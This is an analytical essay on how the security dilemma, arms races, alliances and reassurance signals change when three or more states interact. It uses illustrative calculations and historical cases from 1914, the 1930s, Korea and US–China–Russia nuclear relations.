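Between two states, cheap defence can end an arms race even if neither knows what the other wants. When there are three or more, each must also decide how many of the others it might have to fight at once. Jervis calls the security dilemma insoluble when every state fears that many others would join an attack on it instead of coming to its aid. He quotes Winston Churchill, who as head of the British navy worried about small states buying large warships. Churchill wrote that these states did not need navies to survive: "It is sport to them. It is death to us." He feared that those ships could be used against Britain after a purchase, a diplomatic deal or a threat.

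### How rivals' arms add up

An illustrative calculation shows how much the number of rivals can matter. Suppose there are *n* equal states. Each wants a fixed level of forces, *b*, which it would want even if no other state were armed, plus a fraction, *d*, of the others' combined forces. The fraction *d* corresponds to *k* in the two-state arms race, so a low *d* means that defence is strong.

If every state ends up with the same forces, *F*, then *F* = *b* + *d*(*n* − 1)*F*, which gives

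*F* = *b* / (1 − *d*(*n* − 1)).

Let *b* be 10 and *d* be 0.4, so that one defending unit offsets two and a half attacking ones. Two states settle at 16.7 units each, and three settle at 50 each. With four states, the buildup never stops. If each starts with 10 units, it faces a combined 30 from the other three and builds up to 22. Each then faces 66 units and builds up to 36.4, and after that to 53.7. Each increase is 1.2 times the one before.

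| Number of states | Forces of each if *d* = 0.4 | Forces of each if *d* = 0.2 | Forces of each if *d* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 11.1 |
| 3 | 50 | 16.7 | 12.5 |
| 4 | no limit | 25 | 14.3 |
| 5 | no limit | 50 | 16.7 |
| 6 | no limit | no limit | 20 |

The race among *n* states stops only if *d* is below 1/(*n* − 1). With two states the threshold is 1, so any advantage for defence is enough. With three states *d* must be below one half, and with eleven it must be below one tenth. Stronger defence always helps, but an advantage large enough to stop a race between two states may be too small to stop one among four.

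Hunter's model in *Mathematical Models of a Three-Nation Arms Race* (1980) predicts an arms race without limit when each of three nations is against the other two, because each fears that the other two will ally. When two of them openly ally against the third, the model predicts that arms will rise until the weaker side approaches parity, and then both sides will reduce them. An open alliance can therefore limit arming better than a three-way rivalry, because it reduces the race to two sides.

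The results in the table depend heavily on the assumption that each state prepares to fight all the others together. If each state instead expects to fight only one rival at a time and can move its forces to meet whichever one attacks, it needs 10 + 0.4*F*, and every state settles at 16.7 units however many states there are. More generally, the forces a state thinks it needs depend on how many rivals it thinks might attack together, which governments have to estimate because they cannot count it as they count missiles. A cautious government will guess high, but Jervis points out that it is next to impossible for every state to be strong enough to hold off several neighbours alone.

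### Arms that stay out of the sum

States add up their rivals' forces because those forces might attack together, which forts and fixed guns cannot do. Suppose that only a share, *s*, of each state's forces can attack, and that outsiders can tell which share it is. Each state then needs to offset only that part, and the formula becomes

*F* = *b* / (1 − *ds*(*n* − 1)).

With *d* still at 0.4, four states whose forces are half offensive settle at 25 units each. If none of their forces can attack, each state stops at 10 units, however many states there are. But if states cannot tell offensive arms from defensive ones, each has to treat all of its rivals' arms as a threat. Four states will then race without limit, even if half of their arms are purely defensive.

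Adding states therefore weakens distinguishability much less than it weakens defensive advantage. Jervis rated distinguishability the more powerful of his two variables for pairs of states, and the difference in their power grows as the number of states rises.

A defence on one border can free an army to attack across another. Jervis cites a 1936 remark by the German foreign minister, as reported by Churchill. The minister said that once Germany had fortified its western border and Central Europe realised that France could not get in, "all these countries will begin to feel very differently about their foreign policies". The forts would cut off the countries that relied on France for protection, without threatening France itself.

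Events over the next three years proved him right. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, compare Germany's position in the west during the Munich crisis of September 1938 with its position a year later. In 1938 the fortifications had 517 bunkers, some with concrete that had not yet set. Invading Czechoslovakia would have taken most of the German army and given France a seven-to-one advantage in the west. By September 1939 there were 11,283 bunkers, and Germany could keep 35 divisions in the west while it invaded Poland, compared with eight in 1938. Christensen and Snyder think that by then even an all-out French attack would probably not have saved Poland.

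Germany's bunkers facing France looked purely defensive to a French general, but they also helped make the conquest of Poland possible. They would have been harmless to everyone only if Germany had had no mobile army to send east. States can leave purely defensive arms out of their threat assessments only if they judge each other's forces as a whole, including what those forces could do to other states.

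### When the third state helps the victim

A third state can also make defence easier. Suppose three states have equal forces and one attacks another. The defence holds if the defending side has at least *d* times the attacking side's forces, so the outcome depends on which side, if any, the third state joins.

| What the third state does | Highest *d* at which the defence holds |
|---|---|
| Joins the attacker | 0.5 |
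| Stays out | 1 |
| Joins the victim | 2 |

If the third state joins the victim, the two can hold off the attacker even when it takes up to two defending units to stop one attacking unit. Between two equal states, an attacker with that advantage would win.

Reliable help also reduces how much states need to arm in peacetime. Suppose each of the three states can count on one of the others to help it if the third attacks. The two defenders' combined forces then have to equal 10 + 0.4*F*, so 2*F* = 10 + 0.4*F*, and each state needs only 6.25 units. With the same weapons, each state needed 50 units when it feared that the other two would combine against it.

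The outcome then depends on which side each state expects the others to take. According to Schweller's *Bandwagoning for Profit* (1994), scholars have traditionally held that states band together against a growing power, whereas practitioners through the ages have expected states to join the stronger side. If governments think as the practitioners do, each may arm as though all the others would join its attacker, even when most would help the victim.

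Jervis supports the scholars' view by arguing that fear holds a coalition together better than the hope of gain, because the spoils of conquest are uncertain and the partners can expect to quarrel over them. Most large campaigns of expansion were the work of one dominant state, such as Napoleon's France or Hitler's Germany, while coalitions of states with roughly equal power have usually defended the existing order. But defensive coalitions are fragile too. Three coalitions against Napoleon broke up before another defeated him, partly because their members had different aims and partly because each member hoped the others would do the fighting.

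In a working paper that uses data on international disputes from 1816 to 2014, however, the Princeton political scientist Ruggiero finds that countries tend to join the stronger side. Ruggiero also finds that economic ties between countries make possible joiners less willing to fight, which keeps wars smaller but leads to more attacks. The paper's estimates suggest that China is becoming less willing to go to war over Taiwan, because it is more likely to face the United States and less likely to get help from Russia. A state's decision to go to war with another can therefore depend heavily on what the two expect other states to do, even if neither side's weapons change.

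### A state between two rivals

Germany before 1914 is Jervis's main example of a state facing combined rivals. It had bad relations with France and Russia, its powerful neighbours on either side, and could not hold off both at once. It therefore had to be ready to beat one quickly and then turn on the other. Jervis thinks that even a German government with no wish to expand would almost have had to adopt something like the Schlieffen Plan, which called for defeating France first.

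If either France or Russia stood aside while Germany fought the other, Germany would come to dominate the continent, whether or not it had set out to. France and Russia therefore had to make sure that Germany could not defeat them one at a time, which made Germany less safe. Even if all three were security-seeking states, their needs could still have been incompatible.

Later in the same article, however, Jervis writes that strong defences could have made Germany secure on both sides. His two judgements are compatible because a state can defend two fronts, but it needs a larger defensive advantage than it would against one neighbour. In the illustration, a state facing two rivals of its own size needs *d* to be no higher than one half.

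Germany once had a plan closer to this. According to Christensen and Snyder, the elder Moltke, Schlieffen's mentor, wanted to hold strong positions against France and make only a limited attack on Russia. If France had then hesitated to attack those positions, the war might have stayed in Eastern Europe. Schlieffen rejected the idea because he thought the French would easily overrun the German defences once most of the army had gone east. Christensen and Snyder believe that he and his successors greatly exaggerated France's power to attack.

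### Protecting an ally can require an army that attacks

A state with allies to protect may need offensive forces even when its own borders are safe. After the First World War, France promised to defend allies in Eastern Europe, and it could keep that promise only by invading Germany from the west. A French army able to do this would have endangered Germany even if Germany had no ambitions in Eastern Europe, since nobody could guarantee that France would not want to expand later.

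In principle, France could have built an army strong enough to invade while German forces were busy in the east but too weak to defeat a Germany that kept its forces at home. Suppose Germany has 100 units and would need to send 60 of them east, and *d* is one half. The remaining 40 units could stop an attack by up to 80 French units, while all 100 could stop up to 200. Any French army between 80 and 200 units would therefore protect the allies and leave a peaceful Germany safe.

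Jervis thinks such a balance is very hard to achieve because states usually calculate conservatively. If French planners in this example wanted twice the minimum, they would ask for 160 units. If German planners wanted the same margin, they would object to anything above 100. No army size would satisfy both, even though the weapons favour defence by two to one. Jervis adds that the French case is largely hypothetical, since France did not intend to keep its promises once Germany became strong.

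For most of its history, the United States was far from any strong enemy and largely self-sufficient, so it could protect itself cheaply without threatening anyone. Its commitments after the Second World War changed that. If it could credibly threaten nuclear retaliation for a Soviet attack on Western Europe, it was also a threat to the Soviet Union, though a reduced one.

Jervis accepts an argument by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn that these needs did not clash completely. The United States could deter an attack on Europe without being able to disarm the Soviet Union in a first strike. The prospect of Soviet retaliation would then keep the United States from attacking unless it expected that holding back would lead to an enormous loss, such as the loss of Europe.

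Commitments to defend allies weaken the case for relying on the distinction between offensive and defensive arms. A security-seeking state with allies has a defensive reason to buy the same mobile forces as a greedy state, so observers can infer less about its aims from its purchases. Other states also have to account for those forces in their own military planning. A commitment that makes an ally safer, and may let it arm less, can therefore lead a third party to arm more.

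### Allies that follow and allies that wait

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued that a system with several great powers tends to produce two opposite mistakes. In chain-ganging, a state follows a reckless ally into war because it could not survive the ally's defeat. In buck-passing, a state leaves others to stop a rising power, hoping to save its own strength. Christensen and Snyder object that a theory that can explain either policy cannot predict which one a government will choose. They predict the choice from how governments perceive the offence-defence balance.

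If governments think attack is easy, they expect an ally to fall within weeks unless they help at once, so they commit fully and in advance. If they think defence is strong, they have reason to wait, because the victim may stop the attacker alone, and even a victorious attacker will come out of the war too weak to be much of a threat.

Jervis describes a related effect of the wars that Bismarck won. In 1870 Napoleon III at first thought he would have plenty of time to bring Austria in on his side. After watching him lose, other governments recruited allies in peacetime to avoid repeating his mistake. Europe hardened into two camps, and the tension between them rose.

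Some of Christensen and Snyder's best evidence comes from Russia's behaviour before 1914. As late as 1910, Russian staff officers expected Germany to aim its main attack at Russia if war broke out over the Balkans, yet they resisted a tighter alliance with France. They became more willing after about 1911, although by then they expected Germany to attack France first, because they now believed that the fighting in the west would end quickly and that a beaten France might make a separate peace. In August 1914 Russia invaded East Prussia before its army had fully mobilised, and lost an army of 100,000 men at Tannenberg.

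Britain, with the English Channel and a strong fleet to protect it, limited its first contribution to about four divisions.

By the late 1930s, memories of trench warfare had persuaded most governments that attack was slow and bloody. Stalin expected France and Britain to hold out long without Soviet help, and the speed of the French collapse in 1940 astonished him. French leaders left the invasion route through Belgium open instead of extending their fortifications to the sea, so that Britain would have to help defend it. The British war minister, Leslie Hore-Belisha, argued for announcing that no British army would ever come, so that France would have to finish the line by itself.

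Strong defences may therefore discourage third parties from helping, a drawback that does not arise between two states. This does little harm if defence really is strong, because the victim can manage alone, but it is dangerous if governments overrate defence. Suppose three equal states believe that *d* is one half when it is really 1.5. One attacks another, the third stays out, and the victim falls. If the attacker then takes over the victim's forces, the last state faces two units for each of its own and would need three times the forces it has. Had it helped at the start, the two defenders would have had two units for every attacking unit, more than the 1.5 they needed.

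Hitler's gains roughly followed this pattern. By taking Czechoslovakia without a fight, Germany removed 34 divisions that might have opposed it and acquired the Skoda arms works.

Home defence can also make a state more willing to help others. After Munich, the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, moved spending from bombers to fighters, and by mid-1939 he thought a German air attack on Britain would probably fail. Christensen and Snyder argue that this made him less afraid to guarantee Poland. A state that feels safe may see less need to help others or less risk in doing so, and the theory does not predict which effect will be larger.

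The evidence for the theory comes mainly from two wars among the same few powers, and some of it fits the theory poorly. During the Munich crisis, the French chief of staff, Maurice Gamelin, told French politicians that attacking the German fortifications would be "a modernized Somme", but told Chamberlain that a joint attack would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder acknowledge that French leaders seem to have adjusted their estimates of defensive strength to suit a policy they already wanted. They still think the French really believed that France and Britain could hold off Germany together.

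*Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) rejects the other half of the theory, arguing that the logic of chain-ganging is flawed and that the First World War was not a case of it. It draws partly on research into how states restrain their allies. Its argument is a serious objection to the claim that alliances dragged Europe into war, but a weaker objection to the narrower claim that Russia attacked early because it expected the war in the west to be decided quickly.

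### Models of three states and of many

*Alliances and strategic advantage in sequential-move contests* (Chang and Sellak, 2025) analyses a contest in which three identical players compete for a single prize. Each player's chance of winning is its share of all the arms bought, and whoever commits to a level of arms first counts as the attacker. Two of the players may arm separately, each to maximise its own gain, or jointly, to maximise their combined gain. With a prize worth 144, the paper's formulas give these results.

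| | Arms of each of the pair | Arms of the third player | Total arms | Third player's chance of winning | Third player's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three arm at once, separately | 32 | 32 | 96 | 1/3 | 16 |
| Third player attacks, pair arms separately | 27 | 54 | 108 | 1/2 | 18 |
| Third player attacks, pair arms jointly | 18 | 36 | 72 | 1/2 | 36 |

Joint arming cuts the total by a third. The two defenders win as often as before and spend less, so both gain from the alliance as long as each can expect between three eighths and five eighths of the prize. They save because defenders who arm separately also compete with each other. The trade-off is different for two attackers who commit first, because arming jointly lowers their combined chance of beating a lone defender from three quarters to one half.

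Chang and Sellak conclude that a lone attacker has an advantage over separate defenders, and that an alliance between the defenders removes this advantage and deters attack, but their own numbers do not support this. The attacker's chance of winning is one half whether or not the defenders ally, and its expected gain doubles when they do, because the contest becomes cheaper. The attacker seems to lose its advantage only because Chang and Sellak compare its arms with each defender's when the defenders are separate and with both defenders' combined arms when they ally. They also misdescribe one of their historical examples, the 1967 war, as an Arab offensive against Israel, when Israel struck first.

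The model shows how much states can save when two of them stop arming against each other, but it cannot be used to test whether defensive weapons would help, because it gives a unit of arms the same value in attack as in defence.

Özgüler (2013), in *Conflictual Peacetime International Politics*, reaches a more hopeful result for any number of states. In the model, each state divides a fixed stock of military resources among the other states. A state is secure against a rival if it directs at least as much against the rival as the rival directs against it. Özgüler proves that every pair of states can balance each other exactly if and only if no state holds more than half of all the resources.

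For example, suppose three states have 5, 4 and 3 units. The first directs 3 units against the second and 2 against the third. The second and third each direct 1 unit against the other and the rest against the first. Each pair is then evenly matched, although the states' totals are unequal.

Cautious states also reach such a balance without intending to. If each state tries to make its weakest pairing as strong as possible, a state with forces to spare against one rival will move them to wherever it is most exposed. The others will respond, and once all the pairs are level, no state can improve its weakest pairing any further.

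In one of Özgüler's examples, two of four states start out evenly matched and stronger than the other two. Each strong state then withdraws forces from its weaker rivals to try to gain on the other strong state, and all four end up evenly matched. If states instead care only about correcting their weaknesses, the two strong states can go on dominating the others.

Özgüler acknowledges that the balance is fragile, because the slightest shift leaves some state insecure. Three states have only one set of allocations that balances every pair, but four usually have infinitely many, so states that all want a balance may aim for different ones and reach none. Each may then take the others' mistake for hostility.

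The balance also depends on the rivals continuing to guard against each other. The state with 5 units is safe because only 5 of its rivals' 7 units are aimed at it. If the other two settle their differences, they can direct all 7 against it. The weakest state, with 3 units, could face 9 if its two rivals did the same.

The model leaves out defensive advantage, which would help with this. If *d* were one half, the state with 5 units could hold off all 7, and each pair would have a margin for error instead of an exact tie. But the weakest state could hold off the others only if *d* were no higher than one third. The model also cannot show an arms race, because it keeps resources fixed. Özgüler's result is encouraging about how states might divide the forces they have, but it does not show that they would stop building more.

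### Nuclear parity among the United States, Russia and China

For decades the United States and Russia treated nuclear parity as a matter between the two of them. The New START treaty of 2010 limited each to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads but did not limit China's, and it expired in February 2026. China's arsenal grew while the treaty was in force. The US Defense Department estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads in mid-2024 and would have more than 1,000 by 2030.

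If parity means equal numbers, three states can have it only if each is content to match its largest single rival. Suppose the United States wants to match Russia and China combined, while Russia wants to match the United States. Both can be satisfied only if China has no warheads. If China built 1,000 warheads and then stopped, and the other two began with 1,550 each, the United States would build up to 2,550 and Russia would follow. The United States would then want 3,550, and each round would add another 1,000 even though China was no longer building.

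Equal numbers matter less if each state wants only to be sure that it can retaliate, because that depends on how many of its weapons would survive an attack. Suppose three states each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and it takes two attacking warheads to destroy a silo. One rival could destroy at most 500 missiles, leaving 500 for retaliation. Two rivals attacking together could destroy all 1,000. Silos that make two states safe would therefore not be enough for three if each feared that the other two would attack together.

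It would be odd for two states to agree to a joint attack of that kind, because each would use up its own arsenal and leave itself exposed to the other. Jervis's point that coalitions for conquest seldom hold applies to nuclear attacks too. But this may not reassure a government that plans for the worst.

Missiles on submarines that rivals cannot find avoid the problem, because the number of warheads a state needs then no longer depends on how many missiles its rivals have. A state might still want more warheads to deter two rivals than to deter one, such as 200 surviving warheads instead of 100, but this would be a single increase that the others would not have to respond to.

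Edmond (2026), in *Nuclear Deterrence and the Security Dilemma in a Complex Multipolar World*, likewise finds that how far nuclear weapons stabilise relations depends on whether states have reliable retaliatory forces. The study uses strategy documents and crisis records from 1945 to 2025. Edmond warns that cyber weapons and hypersonic missiles are shortening the time leaders have to decide.

American promises to allies complicate the security dilemma, as they did in the Cold War. To make those promises believable, the United States may want weapons that can destroy an opponent's missiles before launch. Weapons bought to target China's silos could also threaten Russia's, so both countries would have to take them into account.

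Governments may also want as many nuclear weapons as their rivals for the sake of appearances. During the Cold War, some Americans argued that the United States had to match every Soviet increase, or third parties would think it had given up the competition. Jervis replied that other countries took their view of the nuclear balance largely from the American debate. He doubted that allies or neutral states would judge the United States by the size of its stockpile if most American officials said that a secure ability to retaliate was enough. That position would avoid more weapons-building with two rivals than with one, because the United States would not have to answer China's new warheads, and Russia would have no new American ones to match.

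## Signals that several states read at once

When cooperation depends on several states, each has to judge the intentions of all the others, and small doubts about each one add up. Suppose cooperation works only if every state takes part, and each of the others is trustworthy with a probability of 0.9, independently of the rest. With *n* states, the chance that all the others are trustworthy is 0.9 to the power *n* − 1. That is 90 per cent with two states, 81 per cent with three and about 39 per cent with ten.

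In Kydd's reassurance game, a security-seeking state cooperates in the last round only if it thinks its partner is more than 50 per cent likely to be trustworthy. Suppose the payoffs stay the same with more players, so that one defector hurts the cooperators as much as a lone partner's defection would. The state must then think it more than 50 per cent likely that all the others are trustworthy. If it thinks each of them is 90 per cent likely to be trustworthy, the chance that all of them are is 53 per cent in a group of seven, which is enough for it to cooperate, but 48 per cent in a group of eight, which is not.

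The table below shows how far signals would have to raise trust. The last column gives the largest share of greedy states that could copy a reassuring gesture without making it too weak to support cooperation. It assumes that trust in each state starts at one third and that 80 per cent of security-seeking states make the gesture.

| Number of states | Chance that all others are trustworthy, at 90% each | Trust needed in each | Greedy states that can copy the gesture |
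|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 50% | 40% |
| 3 | 81% | 71% | 17% |
| 5 | 66% | 84% | 8% |
| 10 | 39% | 93% | 3% |

A gesture that one greedy state in five would copy is therefore good enough between two states but not among three. Peaceful states may also fail to make the gesture. If each makes it 80 per cent of the time, nine peaceful states will all make it only 13 per cent of the time.

Kydd's result that mistrustful states can always find a gesture of the right size still holds with several states. The earlier formulas apply if they use the chance that all the other states are trustworthy instead of trust in a single partner. But the right size becomes hard to find. Two states that each see a 70 per cent chance that the other is trustworthy can cooperate without any gesture. Ten states with the same trust in one another would need a gesture worth between 8.1 and 8.8 per cent of the final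 agreement.

### Smaller groups and linked beliefs

These results depend on every state having to cooperate. If cooperation among ten states can succeed despite two defectors, each state needs only seven of the other nine to be trustworthy. If each is 90 per cent likely to be trustworthy, the chance of that is 95 per cent, compared with 90 per cent for a single partner. The trust needed in each state falls from 93 per cent when all ten must cooperate to about 71 per cent, the same as for three states that must all cooperate.

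The states' intentions may also have a common cause, such as an economic slump that brings aggressive parties to power in many countries. In the extreme case, where either all the states are trustworthy or none is, the chance that all the others are trustworthy is 90 per cent however many there are. If only half of each state's 10 per cent risk of being untrustworthy is shared, the chance for ten states is 58 per cent, compared with 39 per cent when the risks are independent.

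A common cause of untrustworthiness makes cooperation less likely when the group could have coped with a few defectors. If each of nine partners has a 90 per cent chance of being trustworthy and cooperation needs seven of them, it succeeds 95 per cent of the time when the risks are independent but 90 per cent when they are fully shared, because the partners then all fail together. When beliefs about states are linked, one state's costly gesture also raises trust in the others, and one state's attack lowers it.

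### One act, several audiences

An act that reassures one government may alarm another, a possibility left out of the discussion so far. The United States, for example, has promised to defend more than 30 countries. It has to deter attacks on these allies, assure them that it would fight, and reassure their rivals that it will not attack first.

Rapp-Hooper and Brooks (2013), in *Extended Deterrence, Assurance, and Reassurance in the Pacific*, examined how deterrence, assurance and reassurance interact in Northeast Asia. They quote the former British defence minister Denis Healey, who thought American retaliation needed to be only 5 per cent credible to deter the Russians but 95 per cent credible to satisfy the Europeans. If he was right, forces that are more than enough to deter a rival can still leave an ally anxious, and the rival will see any extra forces the United States sends to calm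 the ally.

Rapp-Hooper and Brooks use the term "security trilemma" for the way steps against one opponent can unsettle others. The National Interest's *America's Delicate Dance Between Deterrence and Assurance* applies the term to missile defence. The United States refuses to be vulnerable to North Korean missiles, so it builds interceptors. It tells China and Russia that the interceptors are "not intended to affect the strategic balance". But as North Korea's missiles improve, the United States adds more and better interceptors, and that assurance becomes harder to believe.

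Suppose, for illustration, that it takes two interceptors to stop one warhead. If North Korea has 20 warheads, the United States will want 40 interceptors. If China expects 30 of its warheads to survive an American first strike, it can still expect to land ten in retaliation. But if North Korea builds ten more warheads, the United States will want 60 interceptors, enough to stop all 30 of China's. Once North Korea has as many warheads as China would have left after a first strike, the United States can't fully protect itself from North Korea without also removing China's ability to retaliate.

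The American statement about North Korea may be true, but China has to consider what the interceptors could do. If China builds more missiles in response, it will have armed because of a North Korean buildup that was not aimed at it. *Stability at the Nuclear Edge* (Wieninger and Malji, 2026) finds that growing entanglements among nuclear-armed states in the Indo-Pacific strain American assumptions about deterrence that date from the Cold War, which was mostly two-sided.

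The United States has to reassure its rivals as well as its allies. *US Security Assurances and Nuclear Tripolarity* points out that a state that expects punishment whether or not it attacks has no reason to hold back, so a threat deters only if it comes with a believable promise of restraint. Allies also differ in what they want. In January 2025 the United States published guidelines for planning nuclear operations with Japan. *Deemphasizing Nuclear Weapons in Nuclear Deterrence* warns that relying on nuclear weapons to reassure allies in this way may have harmful side effects, because other states see these signals too.

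The United States usually tries to reassure its allies and deter its adversaries, but sometimes it has to do the opposite. The National Interest describes an exercise in Maui with American, Japanese and South Korean teams, in which the United States at times tried to discourage its allies from acting and to reassure its adversaries.

States also reacted differently to NATO's expansion after the Cold War. *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (Kydd 2001) treats the alliance's entry requirements as a costly signal, because states committed to cooperation were more willing to meet them. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic met them and joined. Their entry built trust between new and old members but damaged trust with Russia, which remained outside. How much enlargement contributed to Russia's later hostility is disputed. Western air strikes that Russia opposed, and Russia's loss of status, may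 have mattered more.

### Fighting a rival to win a patron

A state may start or prolong a war with one state to show another that it would be a reliable ally. In *Fighting to Be Friends*, published in the journal International Organization, Yoder and Cohen (2025) model a patron, a prospective ally and a rival of both. The patron and the prospective ally want the same side to win, but the prospective ally cares less about the outcome, and the patron does not know how much less. A "supporter" cares enough to help the patron later, while an "abandoner" would accept the patron's aid and then not help.

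The game has three steps:

1. The rival offers the prospective ally a share of something they both want. If the prospective ally refuses, they fight and the winner takes everything.
2. The patron sees what happened and decides whether to grant an alliance, which costs the patron something and benefits the ally.
3. The patron bargains with the rival over something else. An ally can pay to add its strength to the patron's side, or it can abandon the patron.

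Yoder and Cohen's algebraic argument is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose that each thing in dispute is worth 100 to the patron and the rival, 90 to a supporter and 20 to an abandoner. The prospective ally has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war, and each side would lose 20 by fighting, whoever wins. If no alliance is on offer, war is worth 34 to a supporter (60 per cent of 90, minus 20), so it will accept any offer above 38 per cent of what is in dispute. War is worth only 20 to the rival (40 per cent of 100, minus 20), so it would give up as much as 80 per cent to avoid fighting. Both therefore prefer a settlement that gives the supporter between 38 and 80 per cent to war.

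Suppose the patron will ally only with a state that has fought. The alliance would bring aid worth 20. A supporter would later give up 15 to help the patron, which would raise the partners' share of the second prize by 60 percentage points, worth 54 to the supporter. For a supporter, a war that wins the alliance is therefore worth 34 + 20 + 54 − 15, or 93. The whole first prize is worth only 90, so the rival cannot offer enough to prevent the war. An abandoner would gain only the aid from the alliance, so it would still settle for 60 per cent of the first prize.

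The patron gives up 20 to form the alliance and gains 60 if its partner is a supporter, but nothing if its partner is an abandoner. It therefore has to be more than one-third sure that its partner is a supporter. If it starts out 25 per cent sure, it will refuse an alliance until it sees a war that an abandoner would have avoided.

The two belligerents in this example can know everything about each other, including what each would lose in a war and who is likely to win. In the usual theory of bargaining between two states, such knowledge should lead to a settlement if they can divide the prize and trust each other to keep the bargain. Here they fight because of what the patron doesn't know. Less valuable alliances only increase the concessions needed for a settlement.

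The effect is reversed if the prospective ally is bargaining with a state the patron already protects. It then proves itself by making concessions, and if the alliance is valuable enough, a supporter accepts any offer. The wish to impress a patron can therefore cause war with one neighbour and prevent it with another.

Yoder and Cohen's main case of fighting is China's entry into the Korean War. In late 1949 the new Chinese government badly wanted a Soviet alliance and the aid that would come with it. Stalin doubted that Mao Zedong would stand up to the Americans and repeatedly put him off. Mao had twice turned down requests for help from the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung.

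In January 1950 Stalin agreed to discuss an alliance, and he gave Mao a veto over Kim's plan to invade the South to test Mao's commitment. Mao approved the plan. By Yoder and Cohen's account, he also sent 50,000 to 70,000 troops to North Korea that January, nine months before American forces entered it. In October Stalin asked for five or six more divisions. Mao sent nine, knowing they would at first have no Soviet air cover. For the next eight months China refused all proposals for talks. Mao later recalled that Stalin had not fully trusted him until the intervention, and Soviet aid rose sharply after it.

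The main alternative explanation is that Mao wanted to keep American troops away from China's border. Yoder and Cohen accept that this mattered too, and do not argue that China would have stayed out without an alliance at stake. Their best evidence is that Mao approved the invasion and sent the first troops before there was any American advance to fear.

The case fits the model less well in two other ways. China and the Soviet Union signed an alliance treaty in February 1950, so the intervention strengthened a promise Stalin had already made. American commanders also misjudged China's readiness to fight, so the war was not between two fully informed states.

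Australia won over the United States by giving way on Japan. After the Second World War, Australians feared Japan, while the United States wanted to rebuild it as its main partner against communism in Asia. "We did not trust Japan," said Percy Spender, Australia's minister for external affairs. American officials doubted that Australia shared their priorities, and President Truman would agree to a Pacific defence pact only with countries that accepted American terms for peace with Japan. In 1951 Australia accepted a peace treaty that put few firm limits on Japanese rearmament. This concession was convincing because Australia had so much reason to refuse it. The United States signed the ANZUS pact with Australia and New Zealand the same year.

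Concessions meant to placate a rival can make a possible ally less trusting. Britain and France gave way to Germany at Munich in 1938 in the hope of keeping the peace, but Soviet leaders took this as a sign that the two countries would be unreliable partners.

The signal a patron wants to see depends on what it fears. Yoder and Cohen consider a patron that worries its ally will desert it. They expect that a patron afraid of being dragged into a war would instead want to see moderation, so a prospective ally would make concessions to the rival. Existing allies may also have their own reasons for restraint. Peh, Park and Paik (2026) studied South Korea's behaviour in three crises between the United States and North Korea. They argue that a weaker ally that fears both abandonment and entrapment in a war will coordinate with its patron but also promote negotiations, seek international support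 and offer its adversary inducements.

### When a free promise is believable

Extra states can also make communication easier. In the two-state models discussed earlier, talk often fails because a state with hostile plans gains by sounding friendly. Trager (2015), in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States*, finds that a third party's statements can be believable even if making them requires no sacrifice, because a false promise of support may lead its friend into a disastrous war.

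In Trager's model, a protégé and a target bargain. A third party wants what the protégé wants, but only the third party knows whether it would fight. The third party first says whether it will support the protégé. The protégé then makes a demand, and the target accepts or refuses. If the target refuses, the protégé decides whether to fight, and the third party decides whether to join.

Suppose, using values close to Trager's, that the protégé already holds 70 per cent of what is in dispute and has a 20 per cent chance of winning a war alone and a 75 per cent chance with help. The target is equally likely to be resolute or irresolute. A protégé without support keeps its 70 per cent. A protégé that expects support demands everything, which an irresolute target concedes and a resolute one fights. War lowers a willing third party's payoff by 20. The third party's average payoffs are then as follows.

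| | Promises support | Declines to promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Willing to fight** | 77.5 | 70 |
| **Unwilling to fight** | 60 | 70 |

A third party that is unwilling to support its protégé does better by being honest, because half the time a bluff would leave the protégé fighting a war it would probably lose. The protégé and the target can both work this out, so they believe the third party's promises. A promise can be private because its credibility does not depend on the third party's reputation or on how voters would react if it were broken.

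Promises of support are informative only if the target's resolve is uncertain enough. With these numbers, the chance that the target is resolute must be between about 38 and 67 per cent. At 20 per cent, bluffing is worth 84 and every third party promises support. At 80 per cent, a promise is worth only 64 even to a third party that would fight, so none promises.

The third party must also be strong enough for its support to embolden the protégé, but not so strong that even a resolute target would surrender, because then its support would carry no risk of war and anyone could promise it. It must also prefer the existing situation to a war that the protégé fights alone. Trager gives Belgium as a case where this last condition fails. Britain might want Belgium to resist an invasion even without immediate British help, because the invader could later use Belgian territory to attack Britain, so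 Belgium would have reason to doubt a British promise.

Trager finds this reasoning in the diplomacy of 1938 and 1939. A British assessment warned that a pact with Poland and Romania might make both countries intransigent and so start a European war before Britain was ready. Hitler thought Poland would not have resisted the transfer of Danzig without some British support. But in mid-August 1939 he also argued that Britain would not really defend Poland, because otherwise the Poles would have been more "cocky".

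The documents are good evidence that leaders drew conclusions about a third party from its protégé's behaviour, but weaker evidence that those conclusions were reliable. Britain declared war on Germany within weeks. The Poles could also have seemed less than fully confident because the British foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, had been urging them to show restraint.

Trager's result offers only limited help with the security dilemma, because the third party shows that it is willing to fight, not that its aims are peaceful. The promise is believable only because it makes war more likely. In the example, war never happens without support and happens half the time with it.

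The third party also cannot credibly make the promise that would best keep the peace, which is to defend the protégé only if the protégé does not provoke a war. Once a decisive war has begun, the third party has the same interest in the outcome whoever started it. Trager notes that this promise could be believable if the third party also cared about how others would view its advice in future. The United States tries to strike this balance over Taiwan by affirming some commitment to defend the island while expressing support for the "one China" policy.

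### A large state that the others trust

If one state is strong enough to make a common effort succeed, each of the others can need to trust fewer partners. In *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, Kydd extends the theory of trust to many states and finds that a strong state can promote cooperation only if it is relatively trustworthy. This qualifies an older view that a dominant power helps others cooperate whether or not they trust it.

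A simple calculation shows why its trustworthiness matters. Suppose six states want to cooperate and will succeed if the participants hold at least two thirds of the group's total power. Each small state thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that any other small state is trustworthy.

If all six states are equally strong, a state that cooperates needs three of the other five to join it. The chance of that is 68 per cent. If instead one state has half of all the power and the other five have a tenth each, a small state that cooperates needs the large state and one other small state to join it. At least one of the other four small states will almost certainly do so, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the large state cooperates.

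| Trust in the large state | Chance that enough others are trustworthy |
|---|---|
| 30% | 29% |
| 60% | 58% |
| 90% | 88% |

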